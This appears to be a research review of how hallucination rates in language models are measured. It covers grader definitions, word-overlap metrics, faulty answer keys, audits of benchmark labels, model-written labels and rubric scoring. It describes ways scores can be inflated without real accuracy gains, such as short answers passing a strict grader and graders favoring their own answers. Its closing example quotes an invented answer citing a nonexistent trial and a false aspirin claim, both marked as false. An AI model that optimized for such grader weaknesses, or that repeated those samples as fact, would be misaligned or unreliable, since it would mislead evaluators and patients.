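|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Short | 0.41 | 53.3% |
| Faithfulness | Long | 0.31 | 63.5% |
| Correctness | Short | 0.71 | 12.0% |
| Correctness | Long | 0.74 | 11.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from changing the definition from faithfulness to correctness. This raised kappa by 0.31 in the short format and 0.43 in the long one, and changed about a third of the labels. The longer format raised kappa by 0.025 with the correctness definition, which is within the range of chance, but lowered agreement with the faithfulness definition, probably because a grader that goes through the answer step by step finds more details that the reference doesn't cover. An even longer correctness prompt, with extra rules for unusual cases, didn't consistently raise agreement either.

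Another test examined why the grader rejected answers. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both human annotators had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, cut each one down to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not add or reorder them. Human auditors threw out two failed extractions, and the average length of the remaining 138 answers fell from 48 words to 16. For example, one original answer names Melbourne as the city on the River Yarra and adds that it is the capital of Victoria, while the reference contains only "Melbourne".

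GPT-5-mini graded both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers went from flagged to passed, and only four went from passed to flagged. Elaboration is therefore a major cause of the false flags, but GPT-5-mini flagged 28 answers in both versions. Some of those may still have contained elaborations after shortening, since the auditors checked only that the core answer was still there.

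All of these 138 answers were already correct, so a model that learned to give the short versions would be no more accurate, but it would score far better under this grader. Correct answers made up 55% of the full set of 900. If shortening worked equally well on all the correct answers and changed no verdicts on the hallucinated ones, the measured hallucination rate would drop by about 16 points.

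### A grader that reverses the ranking

The small open graders made a different kind of mistake. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B as grader gave Mistral-7B the lowest hallucination rate of the three models (12.7%) and Gemma-2-9B the highest (22.3%). The human annotator ranked the three in the opposite order. These rates are calculated from the published bias figures, and Llama-3-8B's middle position means little, because only five answers separate it from Gemma-2-9B. But the reversal between Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B is too large to attribute to chance, because the two differ by more than three standard errors in the human labels and by more than three in the opposite direction in the grader's.

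The reversal is a case of differential error. The grader, Llama-3-8B, caught 49% of the hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B's answers but only 24% of those in Mistral-7B's, so Mistral-7B, which hallucinated the most, also had the most undetected hallucinations, even though nobody had trained it to get past this grader.

A grader can pass a quick check and still miss most hallucinations. Before the main experiment, Valjakka and colleagues gave each grader six simple cases, such as a correct answer with a true detail added and a correct answer with a false one added. Llama-3-8B got all six right, but in the main experiment it missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinations.

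The other two small graders also placed Mistral-7B below Llama-3-8B when they used the correctness prompt. All four commercial graders reproduced the human order with both prompts, including GPT-5.4 at its most severe. A wrong definition therefore doesn't always change the ranking, but it can distort the gaps between models' scores. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 put Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B less than 2 points apart, while the annotator found a gap of almost 7.

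### Counting shared words

Many studies of hallucination grade an answer by how many words it shares with the reference, instead of using a language model as the grader. They usually measure this with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts. Studies commonly count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

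*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of how this fails. A model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written replied with a twelve-word sentence that named Jane Austen and ended in the correct year, 1813. The reference was "1813", so the score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. Another model wrote "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the score is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes. By the same formula, any answer of six or more words fails against a one-word reference, even if it is correct.

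In the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered more than 11,000 questions from three benchmarks, and the researchers labeled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE-L counted 92% of Mistral's answers as wrong and GPT-4o-mini counted 61%. The researchers then showed Mistral five sample questions with very short answers before asking each question again. ROUGE-L's error rate fell to 79%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, to 64%. By word overlap, the new prompt had cut errors by a seventh, but the other grader found no improvement. (Both rates include refusals, which made up about 2% of the answers at first and 3% with the examples.)

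Three people labeled 200 of Mistral's answers to show which grader was more accurate. Both graders caught about 96% of the answers that the humans considered wrong. The humans agreed with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's flags but only 40% of ROUGE-L's. The researchers chose the sample to highlight disagreements between the graders, so these percentages don't describe typical answers.

The choice of labels also affects the measured performance of hallucination detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be false, for instance from the model's own uncertainty. Researchers often rate them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A detector based on perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words, had an AUROC of 0.852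 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers when ROUGE-L supplied the labels and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini did. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but that figure divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, and the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Detectors can score lower with GPT-4o-mini's labels than with ROUGE-L's because ROUGE-L's labels depend heavily on answer length. A detector that only counted the length of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE-L's labels, better than perplexity, and 0.634 with GPT-4o-mini's labels on the same data. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964. On Llama's answers, however, three of the six detectors in the main comparison did slightly better on average with GPT-4o-mini's labels than with ROUGE-L's. When Llama also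 saw sample answers, the two sets of labels gave similar results.

*The Illusion of Progress* recommends language-model graders as close to human judgment. This is compatible with GPT-5.4's poor results with the faithfulness prompt a year later, because the graders received different instructions. In the earlier paper, GPT-4o-mini sorted answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and in one sample it accepted a long, true answer to a question with a three-word reference. That is much closer to the correctness prompt than to the faithfulness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, with a threshold tuned for each model's answers. Its kappa with their annotator was between 0.35 and 0.47. The four commercial graders had kappas between 0.60 and 0.78 with the correctness prompt, but GPT-5.4's kappa with the faithfulness prompt was between 0.02 and 0.31,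 lower than ROUGE-L's.

The two sets of human labels also measure slightly different things. Valjakka and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if any specific detail is false, even when the core answer is right. GPT-4o-mini's prompt had no examples of such answers, so the model may have passed some of them.

### What the grader has to know

A grader using the faithfulness definition only has to read the reference to decide whether it supports a claim. The correctness definition also requires the grader to decide whether claims that the reference doesn't mention are true, so it has to know the answer or be able to look it up. The graders' errors in Valjakka and colleagues' data changed accordingly. The table pools the published error counts over all 900 answers, again with the faithfulness prompt before the arrow and the correctness prompt after it.

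| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.85 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.96 → 0.84 | 0.49 → 0.88 | 0.45 → 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.95 | 0.30 → 0.30 |

All four graders missed more hallucinations with the better definition. For the two OpenAI models, this increase was small compared with the reduction in false flags. For Llama-3-8B, the two changes cancelled out, and J stayed at 0.30. Valjakka and colleagues attribute this to the limited robustness of small models on realistic answers. Another plausible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that an 8-billion-parameter model probably lacks the knowledge to tell whether many of the added details are true.

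*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the role of the grader's knowledge. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark after correcting its references. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators labeled each answer correct or incorrect, and a single wrong step made the whole answer incorrect, so the study measures errors of every kind, including faulty calculations and invented facts. The researchers dropped answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, and five language models graded the remaining 1,036.

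The graders had also answered the test questions, so their verdicts could be split by whether they had answered each question correctly. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.46 on questions it had got right and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. On the questions it had got wrong, writing its own reference first didn't help (0.13), but a reference written by an expert raised kappa to 0.81. The pattern was the same for the other graders on questions they couldn't answer. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa, for example, rose from 0.13 without a reference to 0.69 with one.

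A good reference can matter more than the grader's size. Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references agreed with the experts better than the larger GPT-4o did without them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own expert-confirmed answers worked nearly as well as the experts' references (kappa 0.61 against 0.69, pooled over the five graders).

The researchers edited the expert references so that each one led to a wrong result but kept its style. On the same questions, kappa fell to 0.21 with these false references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question. The graders mostly followed the false references and marked correct answers as wrong, although in some cases a grader detected the mistake and rejected the reference. An error in a benchmark's answer key can therefore cause graders to wrongly flag every model that answers the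 question correctly.

These graders date from 2024 or earlier, and current models could answer many more of the finance questions themselves. Graders are presumably unreliable on fewer questions now, but developers also test new models on harder ones. A grader about as capable as the model it grades will tend to lack the knowledge needed for the same questions that model gets wrong.

### Graders that let errors through

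In the experiments with short references, graders mostly flagged too much. Graders flagged too little in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a National University of Singapore study of a task with no reference. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 graded one another's feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models.

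Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. They still looked accurate because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A grader that accepted 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time. It would mark 5.6% of all comments as invalid, and if the true share doubled to 15%, it would mark only about 7.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%), but it also rejected 16% of the valid ones, more than any other grader.

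The study tested only feedback on code, which limits what can be concluded from it about hallucination. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project page of the research group AICET, describes the errors that the graders missed as incorrect or hallucinated feedback. In the paper's human labels, wrong suggestions were much more common than hallucinations. Of the 453 invalid comments, 91, or one in five, referred to code that didn't exist in the student's program. The low catch rate therefore mostly reflects graders accepting fixes that wouldn't work. Jain and colleagues leave testing the result in other fields to later work.

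A majority vote of all 14 graders caught only 19% of the invalid comments, because most of the graders let the same errors through. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four graders objected raised the catch rate to 31%, with 95.5% of valid comments still passing. This rule estimated each model's share of valid comments to within 2.8 percentage points, while the worst single grader was off by 17.6. However, the researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four. They also tried a statistical correction that reuses each grader's error rates from one model to the next, but it relies on an assumption that failed in Fiedler's experiments.

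The presence of a reference probably explains much of the contrast between this study and Valjakka and colleagues' study. A short reference gives a grader a reason to object to anything beyond it. Without a reference, the grader has to find the fault unaided, and a fluent comment gives it little to object to. Krumdick and colleagues' results fit this account, since false references made their graders reject more answers, both right and wrong. A developer's measured hallucination rate could therefore fall only because its new evaluation lacks the answer key that the old one used.

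### Length, tone and a grader's own answers

Longer answers are harder to grade even with the right definition. Valjakka and colleagues gave the correctness prompt to the three graders that agreed best with their annotator (GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7). The graders disagreed with the annotator on 4 to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (about 25 words) and on 18 to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20 to 23% of answers cut off by the length limit. The type of question may explain some of this, because three quarters of the cut-off answers came from TruthfulQA, where the two human annotators also agreed least.

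It is harder to tell whether long answers are really false more often. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the answers GPT-4o-mini marked as wrong tended to be longer. When the models had seen sample answers, the average length of several answers to a question predicted GPT-4o-mini's verdict with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.75, about as well as some elaborate detectors. Models may add more text when they are wrong, as the researchers suggest. But GPT-4o-mini may also have been stricter with long answers, and the 200 human labels, chosen for disagreement, can't separate the two explanations.

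Krumdick and colleagues found that graders, on average, passed wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The gap appeared with every type of reference. It was largest when the grader had no reference or used one it had written, and smaller when an expert had written the reference. A developer who uses the newest model to grade itself without a reliable reference therefore risks understating the model's error rate.

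Two of the graders used by Valjakka and colleagues also graded their own answers, and neither showed self-preference. With the correctness prompt, both were most lenient toward Mistral-7B, another company's model. Llama-3-8B understated its own hallucination rate by 24 points and Mistral-7B's by 38, while Gemma-2-9B understated its own by 8 and Mistral-7B's by 15. Two small graders can't refute a preference found across five, and Valjakka and colleagues do not rely on these cases, but they suggest that other differences between models can outweigh self-preference. Neither study isolates a preference for other models from the same company, which is the more common concern when a developer compares its products with a competitor's.

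None of these experiments varied how confident the answers sounded or gave the graders a search tool. Search should help most when a grader lacks knowledge and has no reference. The experiments with false references suggest that it could also mislead a grader that accepts a plausible but wrong page.

### Where automated graders match humans

When the definition is right and the answers are short and complete, the best automated graders agree with a human annotator almost as well as a second human does. On the 642 complete answers, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 with Valjakka and colleagues' main annotator. The second human annotator, who labeled 213 of those answers, had a kappa of 0.83, and the graders' kappas are well within the uncertainty around that figure. With the correctness prompt, the rates from GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 were within about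 3 points of the human rate for all three models being graded.

Verifying reference answers also takes much less human work than labeling every model's output. Labeling the feedback of five models took Jain and colleagues an estimated 200 hours, and a developer that releases several models a year can't repeat that for every version. A set of reference answers only has to be verified once, because the same set can be used to grade every later model. In an easier test by Krumdick and colleagues, where the grader chose between one correct and one incorrect answer, GPT-4o with expert references reached a kappa of 0.92 on questions it could answer and 0.83 on questions it couldn't.

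A grader that agrees closely with people overall can still agree less on some models' answers than on others. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa was 0.77 on Gemma-2-9B's answers and 0.62 on Mistral-7B's, and Mistral-7B's rate was the only one it overstated by a wide margin. Graders also had more trouble than people with answers that broke off. On those answers, the second annotator's kappa with the first was 0.75, while the three best graders' kappas were between 0.53 and 0.58.

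## Audits of answer keys and model-generated labels

The graders in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment mostly followed the false references that the researchers had planted. Benchmarks also contain unintentional errors in answer keys and labels stored months or years earlier. Researchers who checked stored labels sometimes found more errors than a strong model would make.

### How a stored label goes wrong

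An answer key may be wrong. If it gives 1936 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, a grader using it will count every correct answer as a hallucination. A key can also go out of date. The world's longest suspension span was in Japan until 2022, when Turkey opened a longer one. Other questions have no single right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, mentions questions about the distance between two cities that don't specify driving or flying. Another question was about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian exhibition, but the car was there in both 2014 and 2015.

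Some benchmarks choose the label first and then generate an answer to fit it. *HaluEval* (2023) prompted ChatGPT to write hallucinated answers and labeled them as hallucinations. If a model is prompted for a false statement about the design of the Golden Gate Bridge and writes that Charles Ellis did much of the structural work, the label will be wrong because the statement is true. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, add that answers labeled correct may contain hallucinations the prompt did not request.

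Prompted falsehoods are also unusually easy to spot. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a detector that had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two benchmarks of naturally occurring hallucinations. F1 combines the share of the detector's flags that are right with the share of hallucinations it catches. The team built one of the two natural benchmarks, TRIVIA+, with human labels to fill gaps in older sets.

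Finally, a web search may find nothing about a claim that is true but obscure, and some protocols then label it a hallucination.

### Why bad keys matter more as models improve

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 3% of its answer keys are wrong, and a model gives a truly wrong answer to 2% of the questions. Assume that the model attempts every question, that the grader applies the keys without error, that the model errs equally often on questions with correct and wrong keys, and that none of its answers match a wrong key.

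On the 970 questions with good keys, the model makes 19.4 errors on average. On the 30 questions with bad keys, it gives 29.4 correct answers and 0.6 wrong ones, and all of them conflict with the key. The benchmark therefore records 49.4 errors, or 4.9%, and about 60% of those "errors" are correct answers. If e is the true error rate and k is the share of bad keys:

recorded error rate = e + k × (1 − e)

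| True error rate | Recorded error rate | Share of recorded errors that are correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |

Errors in the answer key have the same effect here as a grader with a specificity of 0.97, which marks 3% of correct answers as wrong. When a developer halves the true error rate from 2% to 1%, the recorded rate falls by only about 20%.

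The 60% figure assumes that no answer matches a bad key. If the bad keys belong to questions with two valid answers, a correct model will match the key about half the time, and the share of recorded errors that are really correct answers drops to 42%. Matches with bad keys can also favor one model. If the key and a model's answer both come from the same mistaken web page, the benchmark counts that answer as correct and a competitor's correct answer as an error. If the developer then fixes the mistake in a new version of the model, its recorded error rate will go up.

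### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

The 3% in this example is Wei and colleagues' estimate for SimpleQA. One human trainer wrote each question and answer, and a second answered the question independently. The researchers kept only questions on which the two agreed, and the two trainers' sources had to include at least two different websites. A third trainer then answered a random 1,000 of the 4,326 finished questions, and the automated grader marked 56 of those answers wrong.

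Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 by hand. In 15 cases the grader was mistaken, in seven the trainer's answer was incomplete, and in six the trainer had contradicted their own source. The other 28 had real problems with the question or key, such as ambiguity, conflicting sources or several correct answers. This check misses a bad key if the third trainer made the same mistake as the first two, so the true share could be higher.

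In 2024, a few wrong answer keys made little difference to the results, because GPT-4o got 60.8% of the questions wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions. It removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled one another, including most of the 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. It also removed questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, and balanced the topics and answer types.

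Haas and colleagues then compared the keys for the remaining 1,218 questions with the sources. They removed 145 questions, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted, and corrected other keys where they could. The 12% is not directly comparable with the earlier 3%, because they applied different criteria to a different selection of questions. The selection may also have raised the share of bad keys. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred those on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all been marked wrong. A question with a wrong key is likely to meet that condition, because correct answers to it are marked wrong.

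Haas and colleagues recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step. SimpleQA's F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, so it differs from the F1 used for detectors.

| Stage | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Before comparing keys with sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After removing or correcting doubtful items | 1,073 | 56.5 |
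| After accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing questions that were too easy | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Correcting the keys and accepting approximate numbers raised the score by 4.4 points without any change to the model. Accepting a range gives the cleanest comparison because the set of questions stays the same. The original key for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and the revised key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A range avoids penalizing rounded figures, but it also allows some wrong guesses. For example, the key to a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 accepts any answer within about 5%.

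Cleaning made the benchmark easier, so the researchers then discarded questions that the leading models all got right. As a result, the average score across 13 models hardly changed, but some individual scores did. Compared with the original benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4 points and o4-mini gained 2.9, which turned Claude Sonnet 4's 2.6-point lead over o4-mini into a 4.7-point deficit. Better answer keys may not explain these changes. GPT-4o, one of the three models used to select hard questions, also lost 3.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 is closely related to another of the three. Choosing questions that those models fail would lower their scores, and probably the scores of related models, even if every answer key were correct.

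The models in this test had no search tools. When Haas and colleagues turned the tools on, performance was nearly perfect. Faulty answer keys could therefore account for most of the errors recorded for a search-equipped model on the original SimpleQA.

### Audits of source-based benchmarks

Other benchmarks test whether an answer stays within a supplied document, and auditors have found errors in both directions in these too. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a widely used collection of such answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The annotators counted true details missing from the document as hallucinations, but gave them an extra mark so that users who care about factual correctness can exclude them.

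The original annotators seem to have missed many hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGTruth++, in which two annotators independently reviewed 408 of the answers and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabeled 2,675 answers themselves and report 1.68 times more hallucination cases than in the original labels. Under those original labels, a detector lost points for correctly flagging a hallucination that the annotators had missed.

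The tenfold increase doesn't mean that ten times as many answers contain hallucinations, because the number of passages depends on how finely the annotators divide the text. Two other reasons for caution are that Yu and colleagues applied a strict rule that treats the document as the only authority, and that they used the new labels to test their own detector.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked a broader sample of statements, drawn from 14 benchmarks that include RAGTruth and several sets of summaries. Each statement has a label that records whether a document supports it. The researchers removed statements that nobody could verify, such as those with an unexplained "this", and balanced the labels, which left 1,749 items.

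Checking all of them by hand would have taken too long, so they used language models to find suspicious labels. Four models gave verdicts on every item, and at least one disagreed with the stored label on 40% of them. Three further checks by language models then looked for gaps and faults in the reasoning behind those verdicts. This left 344 items, which pairs of the researchers reviewed by hand:

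| Outcome of the review | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Label correct, model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The first two figures are minimums, since the reviewers would never see an error that all four models shared with the label. The errors were spread very unevenly. Of 47 statements labeled as unsupported in AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, only 21 remained after the review. Ambiguity can explain at most 12 of the 26 removed, so at least 14 were supported by the article.

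Seo and colleagues tested graders with the original labels and again after correcting the errors and removing the ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. It scored 73.4 on the original set, slightly above OpenAI's o1 at 72.7, but 81.2 on the cleaned set, below o1 at 85.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first on both sets.

The cleaning method may have contributed to this reversal. A label could change only if one of the four general-purpose language models disagreed with it, which favors graders that reason like those four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking to limit this bias, but o1 resembles them more than MiniCheck does. MiniCheck also agreed with the stored labels on the ambiguous items more often than any other grader in the ranking, so removing those items disadvantaged it the most.

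The two audits disagree about RAGTruth. Seo and colleagues overturned at least as many hallucination labels as they added among the 100 RAGTruth statements in their sample, while Yu and colleagues found many hallucinations that the original annotators had missed. Yu's team read whole answers and looked for anything unsupported, whereas Seo's team reviewed only single statements whose labels a model had challenged. Yu's stricter reading probably explains part of the difference, so the number of errors found in a benchmark also depends on how the auditor defines a hallucination.

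### Labels written by a model with web search

Human labeling is especially slow for long answers that contain dozens of claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* used Claude 4 Sonnet with a web search tool instead. The researchers wrote a prompt set called LongFact++, which is ten times the size of LongFact and covers specialized topics, well-known people, research literature and court cases. Open models answered the prompts, and Claude picked out names, dates, citations and similar details and looked them up.

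The researchers counted Claude's "Insufficient Information" verdicts as hallucinations, along with its "Not Supported" verdicts, so the napkin story about the Golden Gate Bridge would be labeled a hallucination. They also instructed Claude in the prompt to be skeptical of highly specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it couldn't confirm them. Together, these rules make obscure but true details more likely to be labeled hallucinations.

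The researchers compared Claude's labels with those of a human who searched for evidence without seeing Claude's verdicts. The two agreed on 42 of 50 details (84%). Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 71% to 92%.

In another test, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 false details. The pipeline caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details it examined. Claude labeled every altered detail it picked out as a hallucination, so the misses were all details it had not picked out. The researchers warn that real hallucinations are probably harder to verify than altered Wikipedia text.

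These error rates may be acceptable for training a detector, which was the purpose of the labels, but they would make the labels a poor basis for comparing models. If the sensitivity is 0.806 and the specificity 0.842, a model that hallucinates on 10% of details would have a measured rate of 22.3%. A model with half that true rate would have a measured rate of 19.0%, which is only 15% lower.

The researchers also had the larger Claude Opus 4 label 224 of the answers. Their detectors scored about 0.01 higher in AUROC on its labels than on Claude 4 Sonnet's, which they take as evidence that the choice of labeling model matters little. However, both models come from Anthropic, so they may make some of the same labeling errors, which this comparison can't detect.

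### Training and testing on labels from one source

If a labeling model marks obscure but real citations as hallucinations, a detector trained on its labels will learn to flag obscure citations. If the test labels come from the same model, they contain the same mistake, and reproducing it raises the detector's score.

Chen and colleagues compared the human labels for the 3,224 answers in TRIVIA+ with labels from a commercial language model. The model's labels were right 74.9% of the time. They then tested several detectors against both sets of labels.

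| Detector | F1 with the model's labels | F1 with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling prompt plus three examples | 0.929 | 0.692 |
| Labeling prompt after automatic optimization | 0.912 | 0.670 |
| Consistency between repeated answers | 0.763 | 0.675 |
| Mistral 7B fine-tuned on human labels | 0.708 | 0.663 |

All four detectors score higher against the model's labels than against human labels, but the two built from the labeling prompt gain by far the most. The detector with three examples matched the human labels 73.8% of the time. If its mistakes were independent of the labeling model's, the two would agree on about 62% of answers (0.749 × 0.738 + 0.251 × 0.262). They agreed on 93%, so they mostly made the same mistakes.

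Random label errors, by contrast, lower a detector's measured score. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the same detector's F1 fell from 0.692 to 0.613. Label errors can therefore make a detector look better or worse than it is, depending on whether it makes the same errors.

This problem also affects the detectors trained on LongFact++, because Claude labeled both their training and test answers. The best detector for Llama 3.3 70B, which reads the model's internal activity, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LongFact. Shared errors can't account for all of that, because the detector still reached 0.875 on math problems, where the label depended on the final answer and not on Claude's web searches. Measuring how much shared errors contribute to the LongFact score would require independent human labels for the long answers.

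Mixing label sources can also distort comparisons between models. *LEMON* (2026) kept RAGTruth's human labels for three older models and used Qwen2.5-32B to label the answers of three others, two of which were smaller Qwen models. A check of the new labels found that most flags were correct. The errors were mainly false flags, and clear misses were rare. If the original human labels miss as many hallucinations as Yu and colleagues report, the newly labeled models would appear to hallucinate more even if all six hallucinated at the same rate. Anyone extending an old benchmark this way should relabel some of the old answers with the new method.

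### Double labeling, adjudication and dropped items

Having two people label every item removes many careless mistakes but not the mistakes they share. The 18 trained annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so about one in nine agreed labels was still wrong. For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues started with two annotators per item, added two more if those disagreed, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. This concentrates the work on disputed items, but an item gets no further review if the first two annotators agree on the wrong label.

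Adjudication, in which reviewers examine the evidence and decide on a verdict, is more thorough but takes longer. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per item, and the paired reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the suspicious ones. At that pace, having two people review all 1,749 items would take around 230 person-hours, compared with about 46 for the 344 that the models had flagged. *Verify with Caution* (2025) also suggests using disagreement between graders and labels to find ambiguous items. Its own results assume that the human labels in LLM-AggreFact are accurate, but that collection supplied 11 of the 14 benchmarks in which Seo and colleagues found errors.

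An answer key can become wrong when facts change, so some benchmarks specify a time in the question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers are fixed or that name a time, such as who was US president in 1995. SimpleQA similarly asked about a particular season of a television show. Specifying a time keeps a correct answer correct, but it doesn't fix one that was wrong from the start. Such questions also provide little information about how well a model handles recent changes.

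The simplest remedy is to drop disputed items, but this tends to leave the easy ones. The LongFact++ paper did this when testing its detectors on trivia questions. It sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The best detector for Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUROC of 0.98 on this set, higher than on long answers or math, but the set excluded every question that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

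Dropping disputed answers can also hide real progress. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are easy to label and 4% of them are wrong, while the other 100 are disputed and 30% of them are wrong. The true error rate is 6.6%. If a new model halves the errors among the disputed answers and changes nothing else, the true rate falls to 5.1%, but a benchmark without those answers shows 4% for both models.

Seo and colleagues put their ambiguous items in a separate set instead of discarding them. A tester who does the same can report how much the disputed answers affect the rate. In this example, the rate would be 3.6% if all the disputed answers were correct and 13.6% if all were wrong. That range is too wide to show a gain of 1.5 points, so the tester would have to decide which disputed answers are correct to detect it.

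## Rubrics written by language models

Answer keys suit questions with short, settled answers. A request for medical advice can have many good answers, so testers often grade responses to such requests with a rubric. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Few developers can pay for that much expert time, and many now have a language model write the rubric. The resulting score usually measures overall quality, not just truth, so it can rise even when the tested model hallucinates more.

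### From prompt to score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical procedure. A language model reads a question and a reference answer and writes at least seven criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake the answer should avoid), and the researchers convert these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A second model, the grader, then marks each criterion as met or not met:

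score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An answer that meets two essential criteria but misses an important one and an optional one scores 2.0 out of 3.0, or 67%. In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

Some pipelines have a language model write the rubric without a reference answer. In a baseline from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the model is given only the prompt. It identifies the task, outlines what a strong answer would cover and how answers might fail, then writes four to seven yes-or-no questions. Any errors in the model's knowledge of the subject can end up in the rubric.

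HealthBench also has criteria with negative points, for things an answer should not contain. Its score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, including the negative ones, divided by the total positive points available.

### An invented rubric for a medical question

Suppose a user asks, "I take lithium. Can I use ibuprofen for a headache?" Ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, sometimes dangerously, so the user should ask the prescriber first.

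Model A's answer is cautious and accurate. It includes an explanation of the risk, advice to ask the prescriber, and two signs of too much lithium, tremor and confusion. Model B's answer includes the same advice and correctly adds diarrhea as a third sign. But it also cites a nonexistent "Harmon trial of 2017" as evidence that ibuprofen raised lithium levels by 37%, and it contains the false claim that aspirin raises them just as much, when aspirin has little effect on them.

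A language model has written this rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. States that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Advises asking the prescriber first | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3. Names tremor, diarrhea and confusion as warning signs | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4. Gives the size of the increase and cites a study | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Warns that aspirin raises lithium levels as much as ibuprofen | 2 | 0 | 2 |
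| 6. Makes no false statement | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 (55%) | 17 (85%) |

Model B wins by 30 points even though the grader applied every criterion correctly and noticed the false statements. The fault lies in the rubric:

- **A false criterion.** Criterion 5 gives Model B two points for a falsehood and withholds them from Model A for leaving it out.
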